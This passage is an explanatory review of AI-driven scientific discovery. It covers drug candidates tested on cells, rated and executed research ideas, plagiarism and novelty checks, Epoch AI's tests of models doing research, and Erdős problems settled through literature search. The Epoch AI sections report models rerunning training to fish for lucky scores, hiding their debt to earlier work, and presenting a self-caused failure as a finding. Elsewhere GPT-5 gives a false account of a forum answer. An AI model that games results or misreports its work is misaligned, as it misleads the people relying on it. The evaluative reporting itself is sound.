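Ripasudil and KL001 have been tested on cells. A good cell experiment shows that a substance, at a known concentration, changes something measurable in particular cells over a particular time. This is evidence of cause and effect, which a later mention in a paper does not provide. However, the conditions in these experiments were very different from those in a patient's eye.

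- The first cells came from ARPE-19, a line that laboratories have grown for decades. Such cells lose some of the features of a living retina.
- Robin suggested giving them pieces of light-sensing cells to swallow. The researchers used fluorescent particles of the bacterium *E. coli* instead because these were available, and cells may recognise the two through different receptors.
- The cells had three hours to swallow the particles, while macular degeneration develops over years.
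- Swallowing more is useful only if the cells can also digest it. Undigested waste already builds up in ageing RPE cells, so a drug that increases swallowing alone could make matters worse.

To treat macular degeneration, ripasudil would also have to reach the retina, at the back of the eye. The drops used for glaucoma act near the front. Even if the drug reached the retina and increased phagocytosis there, it might not help, because poor phagocytosis might be more a result of the disease than a cause of it, like the fever in pneumonia.

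The breast cancer experiment has similar limits. The highest dose was 25 micromolar, which Abdel-Rehim and colleagues call quite high, and MCF7 cells in a dish have no blood supply, immune system or surrounding tissue. A drug that fails in cells can also still work in patients. Cyclophosphamide did almost nothing in this test, though it has helped to treat breast cancer for decades.

### Systems that learn from data

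Ross King, the senior researcher in the breast cancer study, has also spent years building robots that run experiments. His latest system works on baker's yeast at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes how it combines a database of about 60,000 facts about yeast with measurements of the amino acids in thousands of mutant strains. A program searches for patterns, such as a tendency for strains with little arginine to resist caffeine. Language models then design an experiment, robots grow the yeast, and a mass spectrometer measures the chemicals inside the cells.

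The hypotheses therefore came from databases and measurements, with hardly any reading of papers. The system generated 1,933 of them, and the researchers checked nine, eight with new experiments and one with data they already had. Three correctly predicted the direction of the effect on the yeast, and three others predicted the opposite of a clear effect. For example, the system predicted that extra lysine would make yeast more sensitive to very sugary conditions, but the lysine protected the yeast. When there was a clear effect, the system was right about its direction half the time, which is no better than chance.

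One of the three successes came from having the system analyse data from an earlier experiment on formic acid, which is toxic to yeast. The system proposed that aminoadipate would offer some protection, and the next experiment supported this. The result is encouraging, but Chalmers presents the system as a closed loop in which each result leads to the next experiment, and the researchers completed that loop only once in this study.

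People still moved some of the plates and files and reviewed each experiment for safety. In the university's announcement, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026), King says scientists are still needed to set priorities and interpret the wider meaning of results. The system keeps a record of its failed predictions, which is unusual and useful. The ninth hypothesis failed on data from an earlier control, so no new experiment was needed.

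Anthropic's main biology result of 2026 also came from data. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that agents based on the company's model Claude found a previously unknown enzyme system while exploring collections of DNA sequences. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) reports that the researchers set about 950 agents to search a huge DNA database. One agent noticed the repeated stretches of DNA by eye, according to *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026).

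The repeats resemble CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. An agent would need some background knowledge from text to see why such repeats are interesting, but the repeats themselves were in the sequences, so this is not an example of literature-based discovery. The discovery's importance is also unsettled, since nobody knows what the enzymes do. Hunt (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that the announcement had become controversial by October.

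### More hypotheses than tests

The yeast system tested fewer than one in 200 of its hypotheses. Robin proposed 30 drugs in its first round on macular degeneration and another 100 for other diseases, but FutureHouse has reported tests of about 20 treatments, all for macular degeneration. Google DeepMind thinks the biggest question for policymakers and research funders is how to validate the large number of ideas that AI will soon generate.

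Many scientists seem to have this problem already. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who estimated that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. They spent most of that time on more research. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a substantial need to check what AI produces. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when AI makes the early stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, also reports that AI has helped less in the laboratory.

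The survey records scientists' own impressions, and many of the researchers behind it work for Google, which sells AI. A growing backlog could also have other causes, such as tighter budgets. But AI is still a plausible cause, because a language model can write a hundred hypotheses in minutes, while a cell experiment takes days or weeks.

Longer lists are useful only if someone can pick out the good candidates. Suppose a laboratory can test 20 hypotheses a year and 5% of its hypotheses are true. If it chooses at random, it will find about one true hypothesis a year, whether it has a thousand to choose from or ten thousand. A ranking that doubled the share of true hypotheses among those tested would raise this to two. Ghareeb and colleagues compared Robin's ranking with experts' preferences and found that, on average, 7.25 of its top ten were also in the experts' top ten. Unlike Choi and colleagues,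 who tested low-ranked kinases, they did not test low-ranked drugs, so it isn't known whether drugs near the top of Robin's list work more often than those near the bottom.

Robots can speed up work on yeast and cells, but they can do little to shorten the slowest tests. Dry macular degeneration progresses so gradually that a trial of ripasudil would probably have to follow patients for a year or more to see whether the drug preserves their sight.

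## Research ideas rated blind, then carried out

A researcher can often test an idea about language models on a computer in a few weeks, whereas testing a drug for macular degeneration would take years. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University used this speed to compare research ideas from a model with ideas from people. In 2024, specialists who did not know where each idea came from rated the model's ideas as more novel. By 2025, other researchers had carried out some of the ideas, and the model's scores fell sharply and its lead disappeared.

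The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out in June 2024 and is now far behind the best models, so we can't judge current models by these scores. But the two studies are still unusually good evidence on whether experts can judge an idea before anyone has tried it, and some of the claims for Co-Scientist and BioDisco depend on such judgements.

### Collecting and matching the ideas

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. Each had ten days to write one idea and earned $300, with another $1,000 for the writers of the five best-rated ideas. All the ideas had to be about prompting, which means improving a language model's results by changing its instructions rather than the model itself.

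The writers chose from seven topics, such as bias, coding and factual accuracy. For each human idea, the Stanford team generated a model idea on the same topic. Otherwise the ratings might have shown only that the model preferred duller subjects. The model worked in five steps:

1. It searched an index of papers, Semantic Scholar, for up to 120 papers on the topic and ranked them.
2. It wrote 4,000 short ideas for each topic, working each time from the titles and abstracts of ten of the top papers.
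3. Software removed every idea that was too similar to an earlier one, which left about 200.
4. The model expanded the remaining ideas into full proposals.
5. It compared the proposals in pairs over five rounds, and the winners went to the reviewers.

This resembles open discovery because the model started from a topic and combined published abstracts with what it had learned in training. About 95% of the ideas it generated were near-copies of its other ideas, and each batch contained fewer distinct ones, so asking for more soon stopped being useful.

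Si also picked 49 ideas from the model's pool by hand, to estimate how good the selected ideas would be with a better judge. Only 17 of them were also among the model's choices.

All the proposals followed one template, and a language model rewrote them in the same style. Si checked that the human proposals had lost no content. In a small test, experts trying to tell the rewritten human and model ideas apart were right half the time, no better than guessing. However, the model's proposals averaged 1,186 words, against 902 for the human ones, and the extra detail may have made them look better thought out.

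### More novel on paper

Seventy-nine specialists wrote 298 reviews and gave each idea scores from 1 to 10.

| Average score | Human ideas | Model ideas, chosen by the model | Model ideas, chosen by Si |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

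The model's lead in novelty held up whether the researchers treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The lead was moderate; if the scores follow a bell curve, a random review of a model idea would have a higher novelty score than a random review of a human idea about 62% of the time. The model's ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, but that difference could be due to chance.

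The human ideas were probably not the experts' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea during the study, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of ideas they had worked on.

The reviewers also agreed little with one another. Si and colleagues split them into two halves and checked how well one half's scores separated the ideas that the other half had put in the top and bottom quarters. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. On the same measure, reviewers of finished papers at two large conferences agreed 66% and 72% of the time. The overall scores closely followed the scores for novelty and excitement but had almost no correlation with feasibility (0.10), so reviewers may have given high marks to ideas that would be hard to carry out.

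Language models were even worse judges. Si and colleagues chose Claude to rank the proposals because it picked the accepted paper 71% of the time when given one accepted and one rejected paper from a 2024 conference. But those decisions were public before its training ended, so it may have memorized some of them. On the ideas in this study, it agreed with the reviewers only 53% of the time.

### What changed after the experiments

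In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 recruited researchers carried out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the model's. The researchers named the topics they preferred and then received an idea at random, without learning where it came from. They had three months and spent an average of 103 hours each. They could change details such as the choice of data, but not the method, and each wrote a short paper on the results. A new group of 58 specialists reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

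| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The human ideas kept nearly the same scores except in the overall rating, while the model's fell by between one and two points on all four measures. On each measure, the model's ideas fell further than the human ones by a statistically significant amount. The human ideas scored higher after the experiments, but with only 43 projects this could be luck. The results are good evidence that reviewers had overrated the model's ideas, but weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

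Some of the fall was probably regression to the mean. When reviewers disagree this much, an idea with a high score has usually had generous reviewers, and a second group will tend to score it lower. The 24 model ideas started with an average of 6.00 for expected effectiveness, higher than either group of model ideas averaged in the first study (5.48 and 5.57, averaged by idea). If we start from 5.57, the fall to 4.13 is about 1.4 points instead of 1.9. The human ideas fell by 0.3 from the first-study average for all human ideas, 5.10, so the model ideas still fell considerably more.

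The gap doesn't seem to come from people carrying out the model's ideas poorly, either. The people who carried them out spent fewer hours on average (94 against 113), but reviewers rated their code equally good and their projects about equally faithful to the original ideas.

The change in novelty scores is odd, because an experiment can't change whether an idea was already in print. The second group of reviewers spent about 53 minutes on each review, compared with 32 for the first group, so they may have found more of the earlier work. They may also have scored novelty less generously once they knew a method had failed. In either case, the first novelty scores partly measured how promising a proposal looked, whereas Swanson asked whether the idea had already appeared in the public record.

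Si and colleagues also compared each idea's scores before and after the experiment. The correlation was mostly weak, and for excitement about the model's ideas it was moderately negative. This is discouraging because laboratories usually choose what to test by how exciting a proposal looks. But 24 ideas are too few to show that more exciting ideas turn out worse, and all of them were about prompting. Ratings may predict results better in fields where specialists have more settled theory to reason from.

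### Searching for the sources

The reviewers in the first study could cite earlier papers, and did so in 80 of the 298 reviews, but they were not instructed to suspect copying. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to assume that a model had copied its proposal and to look for the source.

The experts examined 50 documents. Thirty-six were new proposals that Gupta and Pruthi generated with a slightly cheaper version of the Stanford team's software. Four were examples the Stanford team had published, and ten were papers by The AI Scientist, a system that writes whole research papers. The experts gave a 5 if the method matched one or two earlier papers step for step, a 4 if much of it combined two or three earlier works without credit, and a 1 if it was entirely original. They counted only papers available by April 2024, when the model's training ended.

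Gupta and Pruthi then emailed the researchers whose work appeared to be the source. These researchers confirmed a score of 5 for seven of the 50 documents and a score of 4 for five, together 24% of the total. Another six documents had a score of 4 or 5 that remained unconfirmed because the researchers did not reply. Including these raises the share to 36%. The experts considered only two documents entirely original.

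The confirmed cases included two of the Stanford team's four examples and three of the ten AI Scientist papers. Both sets had been presented to show what such systems could do.

With only 50 documents, the 24% has a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 37%. Gupta and Pruthi call it a lower bound because a longer search might have found more sources. But it may also be too high. The source researchers rejected six of the 18 accusations they checked, lowering those scores to a 2 or 3. The remaining 12 depend partly on the judgment of people who may be quick to see their own work in someone else's. The experts also didn't examine any human proposals with the same suspicion, so we don't know how often ordinary researchers would have failed the test.

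### Copying and combining

The share also depends on what counts as copying. Gupta and Pruthi call both a 4 and a 5 plagiarism. An idea scored 5 isn't new. Calling a 4 plagiarism is more doubtful, because a 4 describes an idea that combines two or three earlier works, as literature-based discovery is meant to do. Swanson also combined earlier work, but he cited it, and the combination supported a conclusion that none of the cited papers contained. A proposal that joins two known methods could be new in the same way and still deserve criticism for not crediting them.

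For anyone who cares only about novelty, the documents that scored 5 are therefore the most relevant. They make up 14% of the total if we count only confirmed cases, and 18% if we count unconfirmed ones too. A score of 5 doesn't show whether the model reworked a paper it had read or reached the same method independently, as people often do.

*Nature* reported in August 2025 that the developers of The AI Scientist rejected the charge of plagiarism. One of the system's manuscripts resembled a paper by Byeongjun Park, who thought the methods overlapped strongly but hesitated to call it plagiarism. The disagreement is largely about blame. If the methods match, the manuscript's method was not new, even if nobody did anything wrong.

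### How automatic novelty checks work

The Stanford software had its own check for earlier work, and the copied proposals had passed it. Many systems for generating ideas use something similar:

1. A language model writes search queries from the proposal and sends them to an index such as Semantic Scholar.
2. It uses the results to write better queries, and stops after ten rounds or 100 papers.
3. It scores the papers for relevance and keeps the ten most similar.
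4. It compares the proposal with each of the ten in turn, and discards the proposal if any of them is substantially the same.

This check discarded only about 1% of the proposals. Seven (19%) of the 36 new proposals that Gupta and Pruthi examined were confirmed copies. If that share is typical, the check caught at most about one copy in 20, even if every proposal it discarded was a copy.

A check for copied proposals can fail at either the search or the comparison. The search can miss the source if the proposal uses different words for the same method, much as a search by index terms missed earlier work on curcumin. Language models make this worse because they rephrase easily. Even when the search finds the source, the comparison may not recognise it. If the search finds the source 70% of the time and the comparison then recognises it 70% of the time, the check would miss about half of all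 copies.

Comparing a proposal with one paper at a time can also miss borrowing from several. A proposal that takes a third of its method from each of three papers may not be substantially the same as any of them. A stricter check could catch it by looking at several papers together, but might also reject good combinations, since their parts are all in print too. To tell the two apart, the checker has to judge whether the combination adds anything, which is much harder than recognising a match.

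To test the checks, Gupta and Pruthi instructed GPT-4o to disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. They gave some checkers the source paper too, so those checkers only had to compare the two, and made others find the source by searching or from memory. They also tried 36 of the disguised papers on OpenScholar, which searches 45 million papers partly by meaning, and on Turnitin, the commercial service many universities use to detect copied text. They found both tools and the search-based check inadequate. Turnitin's failure is the least surprising, because it mainly looks for matching text and a careful paraphrase contains little. Each disguised paper also had a single source, so real cases that borrow from several papers should be even harder to catch.

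Newer models have not solved the problem. In October 2026 the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle released a test of how reliably models judge novelty. The institute's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* (2026) reports that small changes to the evaluation set-up could produce very different verdicts. A developer could therefore make a system look more original, even unintentionally, by trying several set-ups and keeping one that gave good scores. Fixing the set-up in advance would help, as would including ideas already known to be old, so that readers could see how many the judging model caught.

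### Thousands of scientists rate newer models

The largest rating study so far is much broader than the Stanford one. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) describes a survey based on 121,640 recent preprints, in fields from social science and chemistry to medicine and biology. Models derived ideas from the preprints, and the researchers asked the scientists who wrote each one to assess the ideas drawn from it. The 6,749 scientists who replied rated the ideas on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and whether they would adopt them.

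Unlike the Stanford reviewers, whose overall scores rose with novelty and excitement, these scientists valued probability over novelty. They also preferred ideas that resembled their own. Both preferences are natural in someone deciding what to work on next, but they would make the links between distant fields that Swanson hoped for less likely to be chosen.

Older kinds of model tended to propose much the same ideas as one another. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, covered a wider range. Rating ideas one at a time can't reveal this lack of variety, because a hundred similar proposals could each get a good score. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) also looks at ideas in bulk, comparing the spread of a model's ideas with the spread in published papers.

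Giving the models papers to read helped only marginally in Evans's study. Jansen and colleagues had found that reading helped a lot when they asked for novel laws, but they measured whether later experiments agreed with a law, while Evans measured what scientists thought of an idea. Reading could make an idea more likely to be true without making it more attractive to a specialist.

No model proposed a null hypothesis, the idea that something has no effect, unless asked, while humans did so more freely. This is a serious gap for literature-based discovery, because most links a program could propose are probably false, and a published result that rules one out can save a laboratory months of work. In an analysis of 39 million papers from 2010 to 2025, Evans also reports that claims of no effect became much rarer after ChatGPT's release. The timing suggests that ChatGPT contributed, but journals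 and funders may also have changed over the same period.

Automatic judges, including the best models, agreed only weakly with the scientists. A small model that the researchers trained on the scientists' ratings did up to 27% better than the leading models and came close to the consistency of human peer reviewers. The small model is useful for predicting what scientists will like, but the Stanford follow-up gives reason to doubt that it would predict which ideas work.

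### Newer models try their own ideas

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested whether models could both think of an idea and make it work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the group asked two 2026 models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a new way of training language models. The target was the improvement achieved by SDPO, a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

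Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gains on a generous reading, or 15% after accounting for how much it slowed training. Sol seems to have achieved this by copying older methods it had access to. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

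The models' write-ups barely acknowledged earlier work, even where their reasoning showed they had built on it. This is firmer evidence of uncredited borrowing than Gupta and Pruthi had, because the reasoning shows where the methods came from, so there is no need to infer it from a resemblance.

Epoch AI also tried newer models whose training text probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest with a method it developed from a partial copy of SDPO, but it never mentioned SDPO in its account. None of these models matched the paper's results, and neither did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the paper's text. So the models had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as finding one. This was a single task, though, and Owen and Bye expect rapid progress because recent models did far better than models would have a year earlier.

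The group has also given models some of its own everyday work. The October round tested six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited answers to so short a length that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented this as an important finding about the models it was testing.

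A second round, in November, included newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met Epoch AI's standard for its employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and tended to stay with their first attempt. They also had trouble picking out the most important findings.

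The models also rated their own output above better work by people. This bias matters when a model compares its own work with people's, and could explain, for example, why Co-Scientist rated its own answers above the experts' guesses. It matters less when a model ranks only its own ideas, although the model may still favour the most familiar ones.

*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the published ones but mostly failed to choose better questions. Epoch AI, by contrast, had found models stronger at suggesting directions than at planning experiments. The standards were very different, since a direction can be promising without being better than a leading scholar's. Missing data and failed experiments also don't affect a design until someone carries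 it out, which is when the model ideas in the Stanford study lost their lead.

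## Erdős problems whose answers were already in print

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems in papers and letters, and often offered a cash prize for a solution. The language model GPT-5 found solutions to ten of them that mathematicians had already published, some decades earlier, and in October 2025 OpenAI staff wrongly announced that it had solved the problems. These solutions were undiscovered public knowledge in nearly its simplest form. In mathematics, finding a published solution can finish the work, because checking a proof doesn't require an experiment.

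### What "open" means

Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began collecting Erdős's problems on a website in 2023, at first for his own use. Each problem has a page with a status, such as "open" or "proved", and a place for comments.

A problem listed as "open" may already have been solved. Bloom explains in *Erdős Problem #486*, one of these pages, that the status "reflects the current belief of the owner of this website", and he advises readers to search the literature before putting much effort into a solution. He can't guarantee that a problem is open, because failing to find a paper doesn't prove that none exists. Swanson's disjoint literatures presented the same difficulty.

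Solutions get lost partly because many of the problems are minor. Solving an obscure one is rarely worth a journal article, and other mathematicians rarely cite the result, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* Even a published solution can be hard to find. As a graduate student, Mehtaab Sawhney spent time on problem 490 and recommended it to other students, then discovered that Endre Szemerédi had solved it in 1976. Szemerédi's title, "On a problem of P. Erdős", doesn't identify the problem.

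### The announcement and the correction

Sawhney, by then at Columbia University, was looking through Bloom's site one evening in October 2025 when he noticed problem 339, which looked too easy to be open. Erdős and Ronald Graham had included it in a 100-page paper that about 700 later works cite, and checking all those works by hand would have taken a long time. Sawhney gave ChatGPT a screenshot of the problem, and it found a published solution on the first attempt.

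He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then had GPT-5 search for solutions to every open problem on the site. They report in a chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that the model found published solutions to ten problems and notable partial progress on ten more.

Sellke's first post accurately described the ten problems as "listed as open", as eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", which was false. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explained that GPT-5 had found references he didn't know about. The researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of the posts, The Decoder reports.

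GPT-5 had given references to the papers, and Weil, not the model, described the solutions as new. Some of the criticism was therefore exaggerated, such as Olson's (2025) claim in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had scraped answers off the internet and presented them as its own.

### Searching by statement

A mathematician looking for an earlier result usually follows citations from paper to paper or guesses at its wording. With GPT-5, Sawhney and Sellke could search by entering the problem itself. This helped with problem 515, which is about entire functions. John Lewis, John Rossi and Allen Weitsman had proved a more general result in 1984, but they wrote about subharmonic functions and mentioned neither Erdős nor his problem. Christian Pommerenke had settled problem 1043 in a brief comment between two theorems in 1961, relying on his own earlier paper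 in German. GPT-5 translated the German proofs so that Sawhney and Sellke could check them.

In one case, Problem 750, GPT-5 also drew an easy conclusion that the published paper had not stated. The paper's theorem about graphs (networks of points joined by lines) guaranteed that nearly all the points in any part of a certain graph could be divided into two groups, with no lines between points in the same group. The problem requires one such group containing nearly half the points. GPT-5 pointed out that the larger of the two groups would do, which gave a partial answer.

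Sawhney and Sellke saw no invented references in their searches, though GPT-5 sometimes overstated partial progress. But *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* also reports that the model told two computer scientists that one of them had asked their question on an online forum and received an answer there, neither of which was true. Someone therefore has to check the paper itself, but that usually takes far less time than finding it.

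The mathematician Terence Tao considers literature search the most immediate use of AI in mathematics. He and Bloom also began to post searches that had found nothing, so that others could see how hard someone had already looked. A failed search makes it less likely that a published solution has been overlooked, but can't rule it out.

### One question in two vocabularies

The answer to Problem 1089 went unnoticed because the people who published it were asking the question the other way round. In 1975 Erdős asked how many points it takes to force a given number of different distances between them. Let g(n) be the smallest number such that any g(n) points in d-dimensional space have at least n different distances between them. On a flat sheet, where d = 2, three points can form an equilateral triangle, which has only one distance, but any four points have at least two, so g(2) = 4. Erdős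 asked whether g(n) / d^(n − 1) approaches a fixed number as d grows.

Eiichi Bannai and Etsuko Bannai were studying s-distance sets, which are sets of points with at most s different distances between them. They wanted to know how large such a set could be. Their work answers Erdős's question, as the case of three distances shows:

1. Let M be the size of the largest set with at most two distances. Any M + 1 points must then have at least three, so g(3) = M + 1.
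2. M is at most (d + 2)(d + 1)/2, by a theorem that the Bannais and Dennis Stanton published in 1983.
3. M is at least (d + 1)d/2. To see this, take every list of d + 1 digits in which two digits are 1 and the rest are 0, and treat each list as a point. Any two of these points have either one 1 in the same place or none, so the distance between them is √2 or 2. The digits always add up to 2, which confines the points to d dimensions.
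4. In 100 dimensions, g(3) is therefore between 5,051 and 5,152. Dividing by 100² gives 0.505 and 0.515, and both approach 1/2 as d grows.

The same argument works for any n ≥ 2 and gives a limit of 1/(n − 1)!. The Bannais had already given the answer in a remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without realising that Erdős had asked the question. Someone searching for Erdős's name or for "distinct distances" could easily miss a paper about s-distance sets, much as a search by index terms missed earlier work on curcumin.

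Google DeepMind's Aletheia, which later solved six of the mathematicians' ten unpublished problems, produced this argument in December 2025. Feng, Trinh and colleagues report in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026) that people then found the 1981 remark. Aletheia's log shows that the system never opened that paper, but the log mentions the 1983 sequel many times. The researchers therefore suspect "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something from its training text without giving credit. The log can't rule this out, because it records only what the model looked up and wrote while working on the problem.

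### Old answers and new proofs

Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia on all 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. The system's own checks left 212 possible solutions. Mathematicians could grade 200 of these, and the other 12 were ambiguous.

| Outcome | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 |
| Correct, but for a reading of the problem that Erdős did not intend | 50 |
| Answer taken from an existing paper | 5 |
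| Aletheia's own proof, but with an earlier solution in print | 3 |
| Apparently new answer to part of a problem | 3 |
| Apparently new answer to a whole problem | 2 |

Eight of the 13 useful answers were already in print. Two of the five new answers solved a whole problem, and one of those two followed immediately from published results. Feng and colleagues thought that none of the five would make a research paper by itself, and that the right expert could easily have found any of them.

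At Christmas 2025 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced that he and a friend had used GPT-5.2 to solve Erdős problem 333. Within hours another user pointed out that the answer followed from a 1977 paper by Erdős himself and Donald Newman (Quanta Magazine, *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, 2026), which appeared three years before Erdős published the problem.

Tao started a public wiki to track AI's contributions. By February 2026, according to Scientific American, the wiki listed about 100 problems that AI had helped move to "solved" since October, mostly through literature searches. Feng and colleagues' list from about the same time contains eight complete and three partial solutions that language models produced without human help. At least six AI solutions had turned out to have precedents: Feng and colleagues' three rediscoveries, and the solutions to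 problems 281, 333 and 1026.

These groups overlap, because problem 281 is also among the eight. It had an earlier solution, but The Decoder reports that Tao found the AI proof "rather different". The result therefore counts as new only if one is counting proofs rather than answers.

The site's totals aren't enough to update this breakdown, because a problem's status doesn't show who solved it or when. At the end of October 2025, 420 of 1,105 problems were no longer open. Willems reports in *Erdős problems in the AI era* that 576 of 1,221 were resolved by 17 October 2026. The increase of 156 includes problems solved by people as well as by AI, and perhaps some that were already solved when Bloom added them to the list.

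During 2026, new proofs became much more important than recovered ones. In May an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which mathematicians had generally believed. The conjecture is about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. The model used algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that no one had successfully applied to the problem. Swanson was looking for links between fields this far apart, but the links he found did not come with proofs.

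For a harder test, Bloom chose 68 of the most difficult and interesting conjectures still open in August 2026. By 29 October, 17 had been settled, many of them by proofs that OpenAI released that month, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The release covered 372 problems from across mathematics. In *On mass-produced math* (2026), Leech, Fraser and Grietzer rate at least three of the results as worthy of a Fields Medal, the subject's highest honour.

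### Proofs and experiments

Reading can accomplish more in mathematics because valid steps guarantee the conclusion, unlike the associations in Swanson's ABC model. A person can therefore check a proof by reading it, although a long one may take an expert weeks. Software can also check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. In Epoch AI's test, a program accepts a solution only if it proves or disproves the exact statement using only permitted axioms.

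The OpenAI report that describes the Erdős searches also includes an example from immunology. A researcher asked GPT-5 Pro to explain how the compound 2-DG, which resembles glucose, had changed a group of immune cells. The model suggested that 2-DG worked by interfering with the sugars that cells attach to proteins, rather than by cutting off the cells' energy. It proposed adding the sugar mannose to see whether this restored the attachment, which is a sensible test but requires an experiment with real cells.

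A forgotten paper can settle a mathematical problem, but in medicine it may only suggest a treatment to test. The Bannais' remark settled problem 1089 in 1981, and the answer still stands. Swanson gave doctors a reason to test magnesium for migraine by drawing attention to Vosgerau's report, but the trials that followed produced conflicting results.

A proof checker has limits too, because it can't detect when a formal statement differs from the intended question. Of the 63 correct solutions that Feng and colleagues identified, 50 answered the wrong question. Aletheia solved problem 75 as worded on Bloom's site, which had accurately copied it from a paper in which Erdős himself had misstated the problem.

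A checker also cannot determine whether a proof is new. For baricitinib, novelty was easy to establish because COVID-19 was only weeks old, but finding out whether the drug worked took trials with thousands of patients. By contrast, Feng and colleagues' longest and hardest task was finding out whether the solutions were already in print and whether they answered the intended questions. At one point they counted nine new solutions, but they reduced this to five as they learned more about the earlier literature, although none of the proofs had turned out to be wrong. By August 2026, Quanta Magazine was giving the number as four.
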